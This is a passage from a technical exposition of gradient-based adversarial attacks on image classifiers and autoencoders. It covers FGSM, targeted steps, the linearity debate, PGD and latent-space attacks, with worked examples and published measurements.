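With two classes, the untargeted and targeted versions give the same step. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's probabilities for the true class and the target, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁) for the true label and −p₁(∇z₂ − ∇z₁) for the target. These gradients point in opposite directions, so adding ε times the sign of the first is the same as subtracting ε times the sign of the second.

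With more classes, the step that raises the loss on the true label y follows the signs of

Σ pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_y), summed over every class k other than y.

It lowers the true label's score relative to the others, giving most weight to the competitors that are already likely. The step towards a target t follows the signs of

Σ pₖ(∇z_t − ∇zₖ), summed over every class k other than t.

It raises the target's score relative to all the others, giving most weight to the likeliest of them, which is usually the true class.

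A model with two input pixels and three classes shows the difference. The model assigns probability 0.7 to the true class A, 0.2 to B and 0.1 to C, and the attacker wants C. The score of A does not depend on the pixels, the score of B has gradient (20, 10), and the score of C has gradient (−10, 10). The budget is 0.1.

| Attack | Direction before taking signs | Step | Change in B's score | Change in C's score | New probabilities of A, B, C |
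|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on A | (3, 3) | (+0.1, +0.1) | +3 | 0 | 0.15, 0.83, 0.02 |
| Lower the loss on C | (−13, 7) | (−0.1, +0.1) | −1 | +2 | 0.46, 0.05, 0.49 |

The untargeted step makes the model classify the input as B with high confidence and lowers the probability of C. The targeted step makes C the most likely class by a small margin. For an attacker who wants C, the untargeted step moves the first pixel in the wrong direction.

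Huang and colleagues also derive the smallest step towards a chosen class by linearising the condition for success instead of the loss. Under the maximum norm, this is again a sign step, but the calculation also gives its size, which is the gap between the current class and the target divided by the sum of the absolute values of the difference between their gradients. They apply this formula to probabilities, but with the scores in the example it gives log(0.7/0.1)/20, or about 0.097, just under the budget of 0.1. They warn that the step may not be enough, because a third class can end up above the target.

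In the appendix of the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried stepping towards a chosen class, though they started from random noise instead of real pictures. They added a gradient step to the noise to make a classifier of small colour photographs recognise that class. A single attempt always succeeded for frogs and trucks, and succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time for airplanes and 75.3 per cent on average over the ten classes. They expected the success rate to fall with more classes, because a step towards one class may also favour another.

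A targeted attack on an autoencoder also lowers a loss, so it uses the minus sign. The derivation is the same because it does not require t to be a label.

### Many small changes

The predicted decrease ε‖g‖₁ is a sum over all input values, which explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues make this argument for a model with a single linear score w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest increase within the budget comes from δ = ε sign(w). If the n weights have mean magnitude m, the score rises by

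ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

while no pixel moves by more than ε. (The paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), without ε, but includes ε in the result.)

For a picture with 12,288 values, weights of mean magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 0.86. Changing a single value of average weight would raise it by only 0.00007. If the mean magnitude of the weights stayed the same, doubling the picture's width and height would quadruple both the number of values and the amount the score could change.

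Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.007 at random, the score typically moves by εm√n, or about 0.008. The sign step moves it about 110 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that noise with zero mean has zero expected effect on any linear score.

The argument assumes that m stays the same as n grows. If models with more inputs have smaller weights, so that m falls as 1/n, the product εmn stays constant. If m falls as 1/√n, εmn grows as √n. The growth also depends on the choice of norm, since a perturbation with a fixed maximum norm has a larger Euclidean norm as n increases.

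Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the argument carries over to neural networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The gradient g takes the place of w, and the linearised loss takes the place of the score. They cite the success of FGSM as evidence. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked images of handwritten digits. Any wrong label counted as a success.

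### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

For some models, the sign step solves both the original budget problem and its linearised version. The simplest such model is logistic regression, which assigns an input the label +1 or −1 using one linear score s = w·x + b. The probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose the attacker wants the label −1. The cross-entropy loss for that target is

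ℓ = log(1 + eˢ),

which always falls as s falls. The perturbation that makes s as low as possible therefore also makes the loss as low as possible. Since s is linear, Hölder's inequality gives its lowest value within the budget, s − ε‖w‖₁, and the perturbation that reaches it is −ε sign(w). The gradient of the loss is w multiplied by a positive number, the current probability of +1, so it has the same signs as w. FGSM therefore finds the best perturbation in one step, even though the loss is curved. Clipping does not change this, because the score is linear in every pixel.

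In this case, the sign step lowers the loss as much as any perturbation within the budget can, but the predicted decrease is only approximate. Let w = (1.6, −0.6, 0.2, −1.2) and s = 0, so that each label has probability 0.5 and the gradient is again (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6). With ε = 0.1, the sign step lowers s by 0.36. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.529, a decrease of 0.164 instead of the predicted 0.18.

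Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign step on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent of those attacked with ε = 0.25. The perturbation depended only on the weights and the label, so it was the same for every image apart from its overall sign. It did not look to a person like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

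Their formula for training such a model against the attack is correct for only one of the two labels. With ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) and y for the true label, they give the worst-case loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). For y = −1, the term with ε changes sign, so a larger budget would appear to reduce the loss. The correct expression is

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

For linear models, the sign step is a special case of a result by Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The result covers any norm and any convex, smooth loss that never rises as the margin y(w·x + b) grows. Ribeiro and colleagues add that attacks designed to improve on FGSM for deep networks do not improve on it for linear models, because FGSM already finds the worst case.

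The guarantee requires the loss to consistently rise or consistently fall as a single linear score increases. A classifier with three or more classes has several scores, and one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all of them.

With a squared-error loss, the full sign step is not always optimal, even for a single linear output, because it can overshoot the target. The two-weight model with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.6, 0.2) has output 1. If the target is 0, a sign step with ε = 1/3 lowers the output by exactly 1 and reduces the loss to zero. With ε = 0.5, the sign step lowers the output to −0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.25, although the smaller step that reaches the target is also within this budget.

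## How good the one-step approximation is

The sign step may reduce the loss by less than the predicted ε‖g‖₁ if the slope of the loss changes over the step. The possible shortfall grows with the curvature of the loss and with the square of the budget ε.

### A bound on the error

Let s = sign(g), so that the attacked input is x − εs, ignoring the limits on pixel values. For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

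ℓ(x − εs) = ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²C.

Here C is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes along the step, at some point between x and x − εs. If C is zero, the prediction is exact. If C is positive, the downward slope flattens and may turn upwards.

Suppose that C is at most M, a positive number, everywhere along the step. The loss then falls by at least

ε‖g‖₁ − ½ε²M,

which guarantees a decrease only while ε is below 2‖g‖₁/M. The guarantee is largest at half that budget, where it equals half the predicted decrease.

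In the two-weight model with squared-error loss, a larger step can overshoot. The model's output is 1 and the target is 0, so the loss after a sign step is (1 − 3ε)². The loss starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of 6, and its curvature is 18 everywhere. The step therefore lowers the loss only if ε is less than 2 × 6/18, or 2/3.

| Budget ε | Predicted loss, 1 − 6ε | Actual loss, (1 − 3ε)² |
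|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −3.8 | 1.96 |

The loss is lowest at ε = 1/3, returns to its starting value at ε = 2/3, and is higher after that. The prediction becomes wrong much earlier, because it falls below zero and a squared error cannot be negative.

A step beyond the limit can still reduce the loss, because M is the largest the curvature can be. For the logistic regression model with ‖w‖₁ = 3.6, M is ¼ × 3.6² = 3.24. With ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees a decrease of 0.1638, and the actual decrease is 0.1639. The bound stops guaranteeing a decrease at ε = 1.11, but this model's loss keeps falling however large ε gets.

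For a deep network, the curvature C is harder to estimate. It is the sum of sᵢsⱼHᵢⱼ over every pair of input values, where Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gradient entry i changes as input value j increases. A picture with 12,288 values has about 151 million pairs. If most terms were positive and similar in size, C would grow as n² while ‖g‖₁ grew only as n, so the safe budget would shrink as pictures got larger. If the terms had mixed signs, most of them would cancel.

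### Networks with corners

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, s) for an input s. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, which means its scores are linear within each of many regions of the input space and their slopes change abruptly at the boundaries. Their second derivatives are zero inside each region and do not exist at the boundaries, so a bound based on curvature is no use for these networks.

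An alternative is to track the gradient itself. The true decrease in the loss is ε times the average, along the step, of s·∇ℓ. This product equals ‖g‖₁ at the original image. If the absolute changes in the gradient entries never sum to more than D along the way, the loss falls by at least

ε(‖g‖₁ − D).

The step therefore works as long as the gradient changes by less than its own size. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) proves a similar result for steps along the gradient rather than its signs. If the linear approximation of the change in a network's output is η, its error is at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length.

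### The argument that networks are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are linear enough for a perturbation designed for a linear model to fool them. Their reasoning has four parts:

1. In a linear model, many small changes that match the signs of the weights add up to a large change in the score.
2. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. ReLUs are one example. Another is the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped units are tuned to stay mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.
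3. A network built from such parts is itself nearly linear over the range of a small perturbation.
4. The best perturbation for the linearised loss should therefore also fool the network.

A network built from near-linear parts may not be near-linear itself, because a deep stack of ReLUs can have very many points where its slope changes, so the claim needs evidence. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to several small models and counted any wrong label as a success.

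| Model | Images | ε | Error | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow radial basis function network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

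The softmax classifier has linear scores, so its error rate is not evidence of whether deeper networks are linear, and the maxout results are more relevant. The radial basis function network is a contrast, because it is far from linear and is confident only near particular points in the input space. It still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. The budgets for the digits and the photographs are not directly comparable, because 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range for the digits, whereas the photographs had been rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

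Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the ten class scores of a maxout network as they moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the plot was informative because the pieces were long enough to see. The network's mistakes also looked largely like those of a linear model. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same label 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the maxout network and a radial basis function network.

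A high error rate shows that the step reached some wrong label, but not that the linear approximation predicted the loss accurately. The loss could change much less than predicted, and the step could still cross the nearest decision boundary.

### Objections and replies

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. One of their objections is that although the effect of a perturbation on a linear score grows with the number of pixels, so does the score itself, and the ratio need not change. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent on unperturbed images. The Euclidean norm of the perturbation needed to make the classifier fail on 99 per cent of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly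 in proportion to the width of the image, and the perturbations were equally visible at both sizes.

This result depends on how the weights relate to the images. Enlarging a digit produces many neighbouring pixels with similar values and weights, so their contributions to the score add up. If the weights had random signs unrelated to the image, the score would typically grow only as √n while the effect of the sign step would grow as n, so more pixels would make the attack easier.

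Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey to change the label, which a person would notice. Linearity alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. FGSM would still find the best perturbation for this classifier. The attack would fail at small budgets because no small perturbation changes the label, not because the linearisation is poor.

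The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) finds no universally accepted hypothesis for why adversarial examples exist and lists evidence for and against the linear explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support the linear explanation, but notes that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests the approximation more directly. Its method finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one linear region of a network to another. The paper applies this method to lines between original images and their misclassified FGSM versions. These lines crossed many regions, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions.

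Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many regions would not matter if the slopes were similar in all of them. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250 per cent. They conclude that the linearisation describes these networks poorly, even over the short distance of an attack.

The attacks nevertheless succeeded. One possible reason is that the loss depends on s·∇ℓ, in which many changes to the gradient can cancel. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every gradient entry has magnitude 1, and each entry then changes by 2.5, up or down at random. The gradient has changed by 250 per cent, but s·∇ℓ typically changes by only 2.5 × √784, or 70, from 784. Real changes need not be random, so this example shows only that a step can succeed despite a large change in the gradient.

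Bubeck and colleagues offer theoretical support for the linear account, at least for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. In their model, an input with d values has length √d, and the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1. A step of roughly constant length can then flip the sign of the output. The gradient hardly changes over that distance, because it changes at a rate of only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers smooth units with hidden layers of almost any width short of exponential in d, and ReLUs if the layer is also somewhat wider than the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the analysis to a broader range of units. Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not show how linear a trained network is.

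### Many small steps

An attacker can reduce the error from curvature by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. For a targeted attack, it starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α sign(∇ℓ(xₖ))),

where α is the step size. The clip function moves each pixel back to the nearest value that is valid and within ε of the original. The untargeted version changes the sign and the label, as with FGSM.

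In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection moves an image to the nearest permitted point, which for the maximum norm means clipping each pixel. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size α = ε from the original image, so projection is needed only to keep the pixel values valid.

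PGD needs to recompute the gradient at the current point in every step, so that a pixel can reverse direction. The formula printed by Mądry and colleagues evaluates the gradient at the original x each time. Taken literally, it would move each pixel in the same direction until the pixel reached the edge of the budget, which would give the same result as FGSM.

In the two-weight model with a budget of 0.5, FGSM overshoots and leaves a loss of 0.25. PGD with α = 0.1 reaches a total change of 0.3 after three steps, where the loss is 0.01. The fourth step overshoots, raising the loss to 0.04, and the fifth returns to the previous point. Because the step size is fixed, the attack continues to alternate between these two points, and the attacker should keep the one with the lower loss.

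Small steps can also get stuck. In the two-valley example, PGD from δ = 0 stops in the shallow valley, before the peak at δ = 0.2. A random start can avoid this. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the attacker draws the starting change uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3. Clipping turns any negative change into 0 because the pixel is black, so only starts above 0.2 reach the deep valley, and the chance of drawing one is one in six. With five random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent.

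A random start also requires larger steps, because a pixel that starts at one end of its range may need to move 2ε to reach the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore uses 40 steps of ε/40 from the original image, but 40 steps of 2ε/40 from a random start.

The cost is easy to count. FGSM needs one gradient per image, PGD with k steps needs k, and repeating it from r starting points needs rk. Mądry and colleagues measured the benefit on networks that they had trained to resist PGD:

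| Images and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

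On the digits, an attack using 2,000 gradients lowered accuracy by only 6.3 percentage points more than an attack using one. The first 40 gradients accounted for more than a third of that difference. For five test images from each collection, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that bad starting points were only a minor problem for these untargeted attacks.

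Mądry and colleagues also found that, for small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. As the perturbations grew, their correlation with the original gradient weakened, and some successful ones even pointed against it. FGSM cannot find those because it follows the signs of the original gradient.

### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

A targeted attack may need a much larger step than an untargeted one, because an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. In the three-class example from the previous section, the original probabilities were 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. A sign step aimed at B makes B more probable than A once the budget exceeds log(0.7/0.2)/30, or about 0.042. Making C more probable than A requires about 0.097. The scores in that example are linear, but in a network whose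 scores curve, a step 2.3 times as large can have more than five times the second-order error.

The curvature of the loss itself also helps untargeted attacks and hinders targeted ones, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores. If the scores are linear in the input, an untargeted step raises the loss on the true label by at least as much as the linearisation predicts, while a targeted step lowers the loss on the target by at most the predicted amount.

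Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and iterated attacks on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Many of those classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. To force a more serious mistake, they targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image, which is also about the hardest target to reach.

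*Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested attacks on all 50,000 validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32, then fell almost to zero by ε = 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable to people as well. The iterated attacks made finer changes that fooled the network more often without destroying the image.

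Kurakin and colleagues give more detailed figures in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The table shows the percentage of images that normally trained versions of Inception v3 still labelled correctly.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, away from the true label | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
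| Iterated, away from the true label | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterated, towards the least likely label | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The FGSM figures come from a network earlier in training, with an accuracy of 76.8 per cent on clean images instead of about 78 per cent. The iterated attacks moved each pixel by 1 per step and took about 1.25ε steps at these budgets, or 20 gradients at ε = 16.

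The one-step attack towards the least likely label did not improve when the budget rose above ε = 4, and it did slightly worse at 16 than at 8. With the same target, the iterated attack reduced accuracy from 23.3 to 0.7 per cent as the budget grew. The larger budgets therefore allowed perturbations that fooled the network, but the one-step attack did not find them. This would be expected if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss farther away.

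The table counts any wrong label as a success, so an attack meant to make the network label a dog as an airplane succeeds even if the network labels it a cat. By this measure, a single step towards the least likely label did at least as well as FGSM. This does not contradict the claim that targeted attacks are harder, because the table does not show how often one step produced the chosen label. Goodfellow and colleagues did count the chosen label, but their evidence is more limited, since their 75.3 per cent average was for ten classes and the attacks started from random noise.

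One-step attacks did have an advantage when Kurakin and colleagues tried the altered images on another network. They altered 1,000 images with ε = 16 to fool one copy of Inception v3 and kept those that succeeded. A second copy, trained separately, misclassified 56 per cent of the FGSM images, 46 per cent of those from the iterated untargeted attack and 13 per cent of those from the iterated targeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks may fit the details of one network too closely. The comparison favours FGSM partly because it leaves out the images on which FGSM failed. Across all the altered images, the second copy's error rates were 52, 51 and 32 per cent respectively.

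### Measurements on vision transformers

The experiments on Inception v3 are ten years old, and many image classifiers now use transformers. FGSM remains weaker than PGD on these models. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM perturbations with those from seven-step PGD while adapting pretrained models to new tasks. As ε grew, the two perturbations pointed in less similar directions, and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. At ε = 8, models trained on FGSM examples were still, on average, under two percentage points less robust than those trained on PGD examples.

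The difference can be much larger when researchers use the attacks to test models. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, kept an accuracy of 24.4 per cent under FGSM but only 1.0 per cent under PGD. The experiment also tested nine versions of a transformer that processes only selected parts of the image. With FGSM as the only test, all nine would have seemed an improvement, because each was at least four percentage points more accurate than DeiT-S. Under PGD, however, their accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 9.4 per cent, and four of them scored slightly below DeiT-S.

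PGD is stronger than FGSM, but it still needs roughly one more gradient for each added step. In timings on another vision transformer, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* reports 0.51 seconds for FGSM, 2.09 seconds for five steps of PGD and 4.04 seconds for ten. That version of PGD limited the sum of absolute changes instead of the maximum norm, but a single step took 0.52 seconds, almost the same as FGSM.

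## From a class label to a target reconstruction

An attacker who wants to control a reconstruction instead of a label can keep the sign step

δ = −ε sign(∇ₓℓ(x))

and replace the classifier's loss with one that falls as the reconstruction approaches a chosen image. Kos and colleagues define three attacks of this kind, which differ only in the loss.

### Three losses

Let x_t be an image of what the attacker wants the receiver to see. The attacker passes it through the autoencoder once and stores its latent vector z_t and its reconstruction x̂_t. The original image x has latent vector z and reconstruction x̂. For now, assume the encoder returns a single latent vector, not a distribution.

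The classifier attack turns the problem back into classification. The attacker freezes the autoencoder's weights and trains a new classifier on its latent vectors, which requires labelled examples of the target class and at least one other. For handwritten digits, Kos and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, which took the 50 latent values as input and labelled 98.05 per cent of the validation images correctly. The attacker then lowers this classifier's cross-entropy for the target label, and can use any method that works on classifiers without changing it.

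The output attack compares the reconstructed images x̂ and x̂_t. With squared error, its loss is ½‖x̂ − x̂_t‖², although Kos and colleagues used an adapted version of the VAE's training loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) instead compares x̂ with the target image x_t. That distance may never reach zero if the model cannot reproduce x_t exactly, whereas the distance to x̂_t is zero whenever the latent vector is z_t.

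The latent attack compares codes without running the decoder, using the loss ½‖z − z_t‖². Kos and colleagues adapted it from an attack by Sabour and colleagues, who altered one image until its activations in a hidden layer of a classifier nearly matched those of another image. Kos and colleagues write the loss as the Euclidean distance, without the square, and assume that distances in the latent space are approximately Euclidean. The gradient of this distance is the gradient of the half-squared distance divided by ‖z − z_t‖, so both give the same signs and the same FGSM step. In the penalty form, the choice matters because it changes the balance between the loss and the distortion.

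| Attack | Target | Loss | Networks the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A label y_t | Cross-entropy for y_t | Classifier, encoder |
| Output | A reconstruction x̂_t | ½‖x̂ − x̂_t‖² | Decoder, encoder |
| Latent | A latent vector z_t | ½‖z − z_t‖² | Encoder |

### The three gradients

Let J_enc be the encoder's Jacobian at x, a table of rates with one row per latent value and one column per input value. The entry in row k and column i is the rate at which latent value k changes as input value i increases. A small perturbation δ changes the latent vector by about J_enc δ, so the latent loss becomes

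½‖z + J_enc δ − z_t‖² ≈ ½‖z − z_t‖² + (z − z_t)·(J_enc δ).

Moving the Jacobian to the other side of the product gives the gradient

g = J_encᵀ(z − z_t).

For a single pixel, this is a sum over the latent values. Each term is the gap between the current latent value and its target, multiplied by the pixel's effect on that latent value.

The same perturbation changes the reconstruction by about J_dec J_enc δ, where J_dec is the decoder's Jacobian at z. The gradient of the output loss is therefore

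g = J_encᵀJ_decᵀ(x̂ − x̂_t).

For the classifier attack, the gradient is J_encᵀ times the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to z. The three sign steps are

- classifier attack: δ = −ε sign(J_encᵀ∇_z ℓ_class(z, y_t));
- output attack: δ = −ε sign(J_encᵀJ_decᵀ(x̂ − x̂_t));
- latent attack: δ = −ε sign(J_encᵀ(z − z_t)).

For the face model with 12,288 input values and 2,048 latent values, J_enc has about 25 million entries. The attacker never has to write it down, because backpropagation computes the product of J_encᵀ with a vector directly. A one-step latent attack goes as follows:

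1. Encode the target image and store z_t.
2. Encode the original image to get z, and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate the loss through the encoder to the pixels.
4. Take the sign step and clip the result to the valid range.
5. Decode the attacked image's latent vector to see what the receiver would get.

### A latent attack worked by hand

Take an image of four pixels, all equal to 0.5, and a linear encoder that computes two latent values:

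z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₄,
z₂ = x₂ − x₃ + 0.5x₄.

As a matrix, the encoder is W = [[1, 0.5, 0, −0.5], [0, 1, −1, 0.5]], and W is also its Jacobian everywhere. The latent vector is z = (0.5, 0.25). Suppose the target is z_t = (1, −0.25). The difference z − z_t is (−0.5, 0.5), so the loss is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, and the gradient is

g = Wᵀ(−0.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0.5).

With ε = 0.1, the sign step is δ = (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The predicted decrease in the loss is 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.175. The step moves the latent vector to (0.6, 0), where the loss is about 0.111, so the actual decrease is only 0.139.

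For a general budget, the loss after the sign step is

0.25 − 1.75ε + 3.625ε².

Half the squared distance between the latent vector and z_t is lowest at ε ≈ 0.24, where it is about 0.039. The sign step cannot reach the target with any budget, because it moves the latent vector along a fixed line that misses z_t. For every 0.1 of budget, z₁ rises by 0.1 and z₂ falls by 0.25, but reaching z_t requires z₁ to rise by as much as z₂ falls. At ε = 0.2, z₂ has reached its target of −0.25, but z₁ is only 0.7 and its target is 1. A larger step brings z₁ closer but makes z₂ overshoot.

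A different perturbation, δ = (1/3, 0, 1/3, −1/3), reaches the target exactly. It raises z₁ and lowers z₂, each by 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. At the same budget of 1/3, the sign step leaves a loss of 0.069. No smaller budget is enough to reach the target, which requires 2z₁ − z₂ to rise by 1.5. The pixel weights of this quantity are (2, 0, 1, −1.5), and their absolute values sum to 4.5, so by Hölder's inequality the budget must be at least 1.5/4.5 = 1/3. The sign step moves the second pixel by the full ε, even though that pixel has a weight of 0 in 2z₁ − z₂.

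| Budget ε | Loss predicted by the linearisation | Loss after the sign step | Lowest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | −0.100 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | −0.275 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| 1/3 | −0.333 | 0.069 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1, the linearisation overestimates the decrease in loss, but no other perturbation within the budget does better than the sign step. The sign step remains the best choice up to ε = 0.125. As all four pixels move together, the gradient entry for the second pixel shrinks from 0.25 and reaches zero at ε = 0.125. Beyond that value, lowering the second pixel further raises the loss. PGD can correct this by moving the pixel back.

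In logistic regression, where the sign step is always the best perturbation, an attack has to change only one score. A latent attack has to bring several scores to particular values at once. The encoder in the example is also linear, but the squared distance to a point in its output is curved, and a pattern of signs that suits one latent value can be wrong for another. An attack on the face model has the same kind of problem with 2,048 latent values, and the model's encoder is nonlinear, which adds further error.

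Some changes to the pixels have no effect on the latent vector. In the example, raising the first and third pixels by 0.05 and the fourth by 0.1 leaves both latent values unchanged. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that every encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has directions of reduced sensitivity. For the face model, at least 10,240 independent directions leave the latent vector unchanged to first order. The gradient of the latent loss has no component in these directions, but the vector of its signs generally does, so part of the perturbation can distort the image with no benefit.

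### What the decoder adds to the gradient

The factor J_decᵀ in the output attack converts errors in the reconstructed pixels into errors in the latent values. It weights each latent value by how much that value affects the picture.

Suppose the encoder above feeds a linear decoder. Raising z₁ by 1 raises all four output pixels by 0.5, and raising z₂ by 1 changes them by (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05). In Euclidean length, z₁ has ten times the effect of z₂. The decoder factor turns the latent difference (−0.5, 0.5) into (−0.5, 0.005), and the gradient of the output loss is approximately

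(−0.5, −0.245, −0.005, 0.253).

The second entry is now negative, so the output attack raises the second pixel, whereas the latent attack lowers it. The table compares the two attacks at ε = 0.1.

| Image | Latent loss | Output loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| After the latent attack | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| After the output attack | 0.146 | 0.046 |

Each attack does better on its own loss. The output attack is the better choice here because the receiver sees the reconstruction, not the latent vector. With real decoders, published results are mixed on which attack works better, and the output gradient can be misleading for several reasons.

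J_dec describes how the decoded image changes with small changes to the original latent vector. If the original is a 4 and the target is a 0, their latent vectors may be far apart, and the attacker can then use the slopes around the 4 mainly to make a slightly different 4. The latent attack avoids this problem with the decoder because it aims at a vector that the attacker knows will decode to x̂_t. Both attacks still depend on the encoder's slopes at the original image.

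Some decoders end in a sigmoid, which keeps each output pixel between 0 and 1. At an output of p, the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for pixels that are almost black or almost white. With squared error as the reconstruction loss, the pixels that are most wrong can therefore contribute the least to the gradient. For example, if an output pixel is 0.99 and its target is 0.01, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is 0.98 × 0.0099, or about 0.01. With cross-entropy, the slope cancels and the gradient is 0.98.

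Ramanaik and colleagues study a related fault in the autoencoder's layers. They write the whole autoencoder's Jacobian as the product J_dec J_enc and examine the singular values of the layers' weights. These values are the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. A layer is ill-conditioned if some of them are much smaller than others. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors, so a singular value near zero almost erases the part of the gradient in its direction.

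The effect on FGSM depends on whether the gradient shrinks evenly. If a decoder multiplies the entire gradient by one millionth, the signs and therefore the step stay the same, unless an entry becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Uneven shrinkage can reverse signs, as it did for the second pixel in the example. Ramanaik and colleagues updated their perturbations with Adam instead of sign steps, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about FGSM.

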